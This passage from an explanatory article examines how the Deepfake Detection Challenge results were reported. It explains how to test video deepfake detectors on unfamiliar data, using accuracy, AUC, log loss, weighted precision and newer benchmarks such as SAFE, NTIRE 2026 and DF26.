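Most reporters took the 65 percent at face value. Kahn wrote that the best algorithm could tell a real video from a deepfake "just 65% of the time". Knight (2020), in *Deepfakes aren’t very good—nor are the tools to detect them*, wrote that it would catch only about two-thirds of deepfakes. That is a different claim, because a detector that catches two-thirds of fakes can raise few false alarms or many. Engadget gave 82 percent as the competitors' average on the public data, but it was the best single score. VentureBeat described the public set as 100,000 videos, confusing it with the training data.

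Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* was more sceptical of the contest itself, saying that some of the main outcomes were hard to interpret and that it had produced few if any useful insights. The first complaint was fair, but the second was less so because the organisers' paper, which Facebook AI's announcement pointed readers to, gave the scores for each half.

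Schroepfer called the contest more of a success than he could have hoped for. He was comparing it with nine months earlier, when, he said, there had been no good deepfake detector to download from GitHub. He also thought that even an imperfect system would deter less skilled forgers and reduce the work of human reviewers. Kahn reports that Facebook did not intend to run Seferbekov's detector on its own site, partly because forgers could study the published code.

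Dolhansky and colleagues called deepfake detection "still an unsolved problem", but also concluded that a detector trained only on the contest's data can generalize to real deepfakes from the internet. Both conclusions are defensible if "generalize" means doing clearly better than chance, since an AUC of 0.734 is well above 0.5 but far from reliable. The conclusions lack a comparison with detectors trained on other data and tested on the same internet clips, which would show whether the contest's data was especially useful.

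Their other evidence, the correlation between scores on the two halves, is weaker than it looks because many submissions were no better than random on either half, and a cluster of low scores on both produces a correlation by itself. According to Kahn, Facebook's researchers went further when they spoke to the press, taking the agreement between public and black-box scores as a sign that the same techniques would work on deepfakes made with new methods. The contest couldn't show that, because nobody had separated the effect of new methods from that of the other differences in the internet clips.

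The most optimistic interpretation came from ID R&D, a biometrics company whose staff had three entries in the top tens of the two leaderboards. In Biometric Update's *Deepfake challenge results show industry leaders are ready to protect public*, its chief science officer, Konstantin Simonchik, argued that the organisers had made the black-box set artificially hard, with lower frame rates and resolutions, and that current detectors would do much better in practice. The article says the top systems would miss over 40 percent of fakes, possibly because someone misread a log loss of 0.428 as an error rate of 42.8 percent.

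Simonchik's argument doesn't fit the scores. The organisers had lowered frame rates and resolutions in the public test set too, and the winners coped with the altered clips in the half made for the contest. They did badly on the other half, which was closer to the video a detector would be used on in practice, although its makeup tutorials and paintings may have made it harder than ordinary internet video.

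The company's president, Alexey Khitrov, said that it could already "protect the public from the vast majority of the fakes" on social media. The winners' results on internet clips give little support for this. At the strictest cut-off the organisers report, 98 percent of the internet clips that Seferbekov's detector flagged were fake, but it caught only a tenth of the fakes. Roughly half of the clips in that test were fake, whereas Dolhansky and colleagues think the proportion online may be below one in a million. Even with 100 real clips for every fake, about two-thirds of the clips flagged at that cut-off would be real.

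## How to test a detector on video unlike its training data

Nobody outside Facebook can repeat the contest's hardest test, because the organisers withheld the half of the black-box set that came from the internet. But the winners' code and trained networks are public, so other researchers have run them on video from other sources.

### Take the clips from another source

Trabelsi and colleagues at EURECOM, a French engineering school, ran the five winners on the 5,000 contest-made clips and then on videos from FaceForensics++, a 2019 research collection. The collection consists mostly of news-style YouTube footage and copies altered with four methods, some of which swap faces while others change a person's expression.

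| Team | Accuracy on contest-made clips | Accuracy on FaceForensics++ | Log loss on FaceForensics++ | Log loss if equally confident in every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 92.68% | 75.24% | 0.6802 | 0.56 |
| \WM/ | 93.36% | 81.04% | 0.4028 | 0.49 |
| NtechLab | 93.90% | 70.60% | 0.7035 | 0.61 |
| Eighteen years old | 92.58% | 92.04% | 0.1527 | 0.28 |
| The Medics | 90.86% | 76.56% | 0.5335 | 0.54 |

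(The last column is calculated from the accuracies. Trabelsi and colleagues describe a sample of 1,000 altered and 1,000 original videos, but 75.24 percent is impossible with 2,000 videos. All five accuracies fit 2,500.)

Four of the five detectors lost between 12 and 23 points of accuracy. On the contest-made clips, the best and worst teams were only three points apart. NtechLab had the highest accuracy on those clips but the lowest on FaceForensics++. Testing only on clips like the training data would therefore have been a poor way to choose among these detectors for other kinds of video.

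The detector from the team Eighteen years old lost almost no performance on these videos. Trabelsi and colleagues left it out of their further experiments on them to avoid a possible bias, which they don't explain. This raises the suspicion that the team had trained on FaceForensics++ or something very like it, in which case the 92 percent would be little evidence of how the detector performs on unfamiliar video. An outside test therefore has to start with a check for overlap between the training and test data. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues made such a check for the newer detector they present in *TwinD* (2026). They used face recognition to compare the people in an added source of training footage with those in each test set, then looked through the 100 most similar pairs for each set and found no one who appeared in both.

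Trabelsi and colleagues also combined the winners. On clips made for the contest, a simple vote between \WM/ and The Medics, the team that shared the fewest mistakes with the others, cut the log loss from 0.179 for the best single entry to 0.138. A small model trained to weigh all five outputs cut it to 0.105, 41 percent below the best single entry. The most accurate combination used four entries and reached 96.16 percent, 2.26 points above the most accurate single entry.

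On FaceForensics++, combining the four remaining entries raised the best accuracy from 81.04 to 84.48 percent and lowered the best log loss from 0.4028 to 0.3303, a fall of 18 percent, although the paper gives 21. Even these gains are probably larger than they would be on truly new video, which has no labels to learn from. The researchers seem to have trained the combining models on three-quarters of the outside videos, with their correct labels, and tested them on the rest.

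### Report accuracy, AUC and log loss separately

On FaceForensics++, Seferbekov's detector classified about three-quarters of the videos correctly, but its log loss of 0.6802 was only slightly better than the 0.693 it would have scored by giving every video a probability of 0.5. Varying its confidence between videos should have improved the score but made it worse, since giving each of its answers a probability of 75.24 percent would have produced a log loss of 0.56.

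On the contest-made clips, Seferbekov's detector had a log loss of 0.196, better than the 0.26 it would have scored with equal confidence in every answer. Its probabilities were informative on familiar video but misleading on FaceForensics++. NtechLab, which had pushed its predictions away from 0.5, had the same problem, but \WM/ did not. Calibration was only part of the failure, because making Seferbekov's detector less confident would have improved its log loss but still left a quarter of its answers wrong.

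AUC would help explain those wrong answers. A detector may still rank fakes above real videos but give every video from a new source a higher score, so 0.5 is no longer a sensible cut-off. Its accuracy then falls but its AUC does not, and moving the cut-off recovers most of the lost accuracy. If the AUC falls too, no cut-off will restore the old accuracy. Trabelsi and colleagues did not report AUC, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point drop came from a badly placed cut-off.

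### Allow for how rare fakes are

Good scores on all three measures from a test set that is half fake can still be a poor guide to how a detector performs in practice. Dolhansky and colleagues distinguish two uses of a detector. An expert who already suspects a video may want a probability as further evidence, and log loss suits that purpose. A platform searching its uploads needs to know what share of the flagged videos are really fake, which depends on how many real videos it searches.

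For the second use they propose weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FP is the number of real clips it flags. The weight α is the ratio of real videos to fakes in circulation divided by the same ratio in the test set. If the test set has equal numbers of each, α = 100 means there are 100 real videos in circulation for every fake.

The organisers used α = 100 as an illustration. For Seferbekov's detector on the internet clips, the effect is severe:

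| Cut-off | Ordinary precision | Weighted precision, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 10% of fakes) | 98% | 33% |
| Middle | 76% | 3.1% |
| Loose (catches 90% of fakes) | 54% | 1.2% |

At the loose cut-off, a reviewer would go through more than 80 flagged videos to find one fake. If only one video in a million is fake, even the strict cut-off becomes useless, because only about one in 20,000 flagged videos would be fake.

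The weighted precision of 33 percent is also an imprecise estimate. If half of the 5,000 internet clips were fake, the detector caught about 250 fakes at the strict cut-off and wrongly flagged about five real clips. Five more false alarms would have reduced the weighted precision to 20 percent. Dolhansky and colleagues cited this kind of noise as one reason for ranking entrants by log loss.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires testing on far more than a few thousand real videos, which cost much less to collect than fakes. A detector that raised no false alarms on 2,500 real clips could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.12 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence limit, or about 1,200 false alarms per million real videos.

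### Compare with people and with video in circulation

Two early comparisons suggested that people and detectors fail on different videos. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared human viewers with two detectors trained on other datasets, using 120 clips from the contest, half of them fake. The detectors struggled with fakes that people found very easy to spot.

*Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), by Groh and colleagues, compared 15,016 people with the contest's winning model and found them about equally accurate. People who could see the model's estimate did better than people or the model alone, but a wrong estimate often made their answers worse.

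*Diverse Misinformation* (2022) tabulates accuracies that appear to come from Groh and colleagues' study: 66 percent for people, 65 percent for the model, and 73 percent for people with the model's help. The model's figure is suspiciously close to Facebook's contest figure of 65.18 percent, which was probably not an accuracy. If someone copied it from the contest, the figures for people and the model describe different videos. People in these experiments also knew they were looking for fakes. In *Diverse Misinformation*'s own survey, viewers without that warning were right only 51 percent of the time. *Is this real?* adds that some of Groh and colleagues' videos showed political figures, and familiarity with those figures may have affected how well people judged the videos.

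*Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest substitute for the missing internet half of the challenge's test set. The researchers gathered 1,869 face-swap videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili in February 2020, leaving out pornography. They could identify the method behind only 23 percent of the YouTube videos. DeepFaceLab accounted for 94 percent of those, a result that supports the organisers' belief that most public deepfakes came from autoencoders.

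Seferbekov's detector caught 93 percent of these fakes with a precision of 71 percent. Pu and colleagues report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, of 81 percent, compared with 77 percent for the best older detector they tried. A detector can flag far too many real videos and still get a fairly high F1 score. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake videos, flagging every video gives a precision of 50 percent and an F1 score of 67 percent, and one of the retrained detectors in their comparison scored exactly that. Seferbekov's figures imply that his detector flagged about 38 percent of the real videos, so its weakness was again false alarms.

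A detector retrained on video from one source needs to be tested again on the others. Pu and colleagues retrained an older detector, CapsuleForensics, on 50 deepfakes they had collected from YouTube and Bilibili, plus some real videos. Its F1 score on video from those sites rose from 77 to 91 percent, overtaking the contest's winning model, but it scored only 48 percent on the contest's own clips. Retraining on a wider mix of research datasets produced high scores on those datasets but no improvement on the YouTube and Bilibili videos.

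### Renew the test data

These results describe the face swaps of 2020. Forgers can now generate an entire video from a written description or a single picture, which leaves no edge where a new face meets an old frame. Four recent tests cover different parts of the problem:

- Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected material that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or sent to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. It includes 45 hours of video, with face swaps, altered lip movements and wholly generated clips.
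- Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, describe SAFE, a 2025 contest on wholly generated video from 13 generators. Entrants never saw the clips.
- Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge*, tested still pictures of swapped or re-animated faces after degrading them with noise, blur, compression and other alterations.
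- Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent generators to make 2,420 clips of people speaking in public, matched to 271 real ones.

| Test | Kind of fake | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024 (video) | mixed | 0.63 for open detectors as published, 0.79 for commercial ones, 0.82 after retraining |
| SAFE | wholly generated video | 0.93, or 0.82 on altered clips |
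| NTIRE 2026 | face swaps and re-animation, still pictures | 0.917 |
| DF26 | wholly generated video | 0.70 for detectors trained on FaceForensics++, 0.96 for TwinD |

The scores in the table are not comparable, because each test used its own real videos and its own rules. They do show that old research collections make detectors look far better than they are. The three open video detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested averaged an AUC of about 0.93 on the test sets in the detectors' original papers, but only 0.55 on the material from 2024. Retraining on 60 percent of the new data improved two of them a good deal. The best retrained detector had a higher AUC than the best commercial one but a lower accuracy, 75 percent against 78 percent.

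Detectors still perform much worse when the clips are altered. In SAFE, recompressing a video with the common H.264 format reduced the leading teams' average AUC from 0.88 to 0.77, and filming the screen with another camera reduced it to 0.62. A forger can do either on purpose. The contest's academic partners had also stress-tested the 2020 winners against deliberate attempts to fool them.

Hidden data still change rankings too. The team with the highest public score in NTIRE 2026 fell from 0.923 to 0.869 on a private set that added one kind of fake and two kinds of damage, and it finished third. In SAFE, the leaders averaged 0.94 on the six generators for which teams could see their scores and 0.84 on the seven for which they could not. Some of those seven were unusual kinds of generator, which may explain part of the difference.

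Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a collection made up mostly of altered faces, but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on DF26. One detector, Effort, had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from the generator Grok Imagine, so it usually rated a fake clip as more likely to be real than a genuine one.

People did better than the paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, suggests. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6 percent of the DF26 fakes, which the paper calls near chance. But they called only 24 percent of the real videos fake, and guessing would have flagged both kinds equally often. The subtitle does fit one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a starting image, whose clips they flagged only 25 percent of the time. That generator was among the easier ones for several detectors,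 while people caught 76.5 percent of the Grok clips that defeated Effort. The earlier finding that people and machines make different mistakes seems to hold for newer generators too.

Large pretrained models have narrowed the gap, but mainly in combination with better training data. The NTIRE winner used one such model, DINOv3. Trapeznikov and colleagues write that all of SAFE's top performers used its predecessor, DINOv2. However, their table lists the second-placed team as using EfficientNet, the model family behind Seferbekov's detector. That team trained on more than 45 generators and scored 0.92, compared with the winner's 0.93.

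The clearest evidence comes from two detectors built on the same pretrained network, Meta's Perception Encoder. GenD-PE was trained on FaceForensics++ and scored 0.70 on DF26, the best of the nine. TwinD, which Yermakov and colleagues published in November 2026, scored 0.96 on the same set and averaged 0.963 across 19 collections of face swaps and generated video.

TwinD's training set included two kinds of artificial fake, both made from real frames. To make the first, the researchers passed a frame through a video generator's autoencoder, then restored the original pixels in random places. The result looks almost unchanged, but the rebuilt parts contain faint traces of the decoder, and most modern generators finish with a similar decoding step. To make the second, they blended a slightly altered copy of a frame into the original within a round patch, which imitates the edge of a face swap.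 Leaving out the first kind lowered the average AUC on wholly generated video by 18 points. When trained the same way with FaceForensics++ fakes alone, the network scored 0.857 over all 19 collections, slightly below GenD-PE's 0.874.

TwinD has not had a blind test like SAFE's, and two of its creators also helped make DF26. It also performs worse on noisy or shrunken pictures, probably because noise and shrinking hide the traces left by the decoder. At the strongest noise level, it did no better than GenD-PE.

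A detector with a high AUC can still flag more real videos than fakes when fakes are rare. Trapeznikov and colleagues found that no SAFE entry worked at false-alarm rates below 1 percent. If the scores of real and fake videos follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with TwinD's average AUC would catch about 58 percent of fakes while flagging 1 percent of real videos. With 100 real videos for every fake, nearly two-thirds of the videos it flagged would be real.
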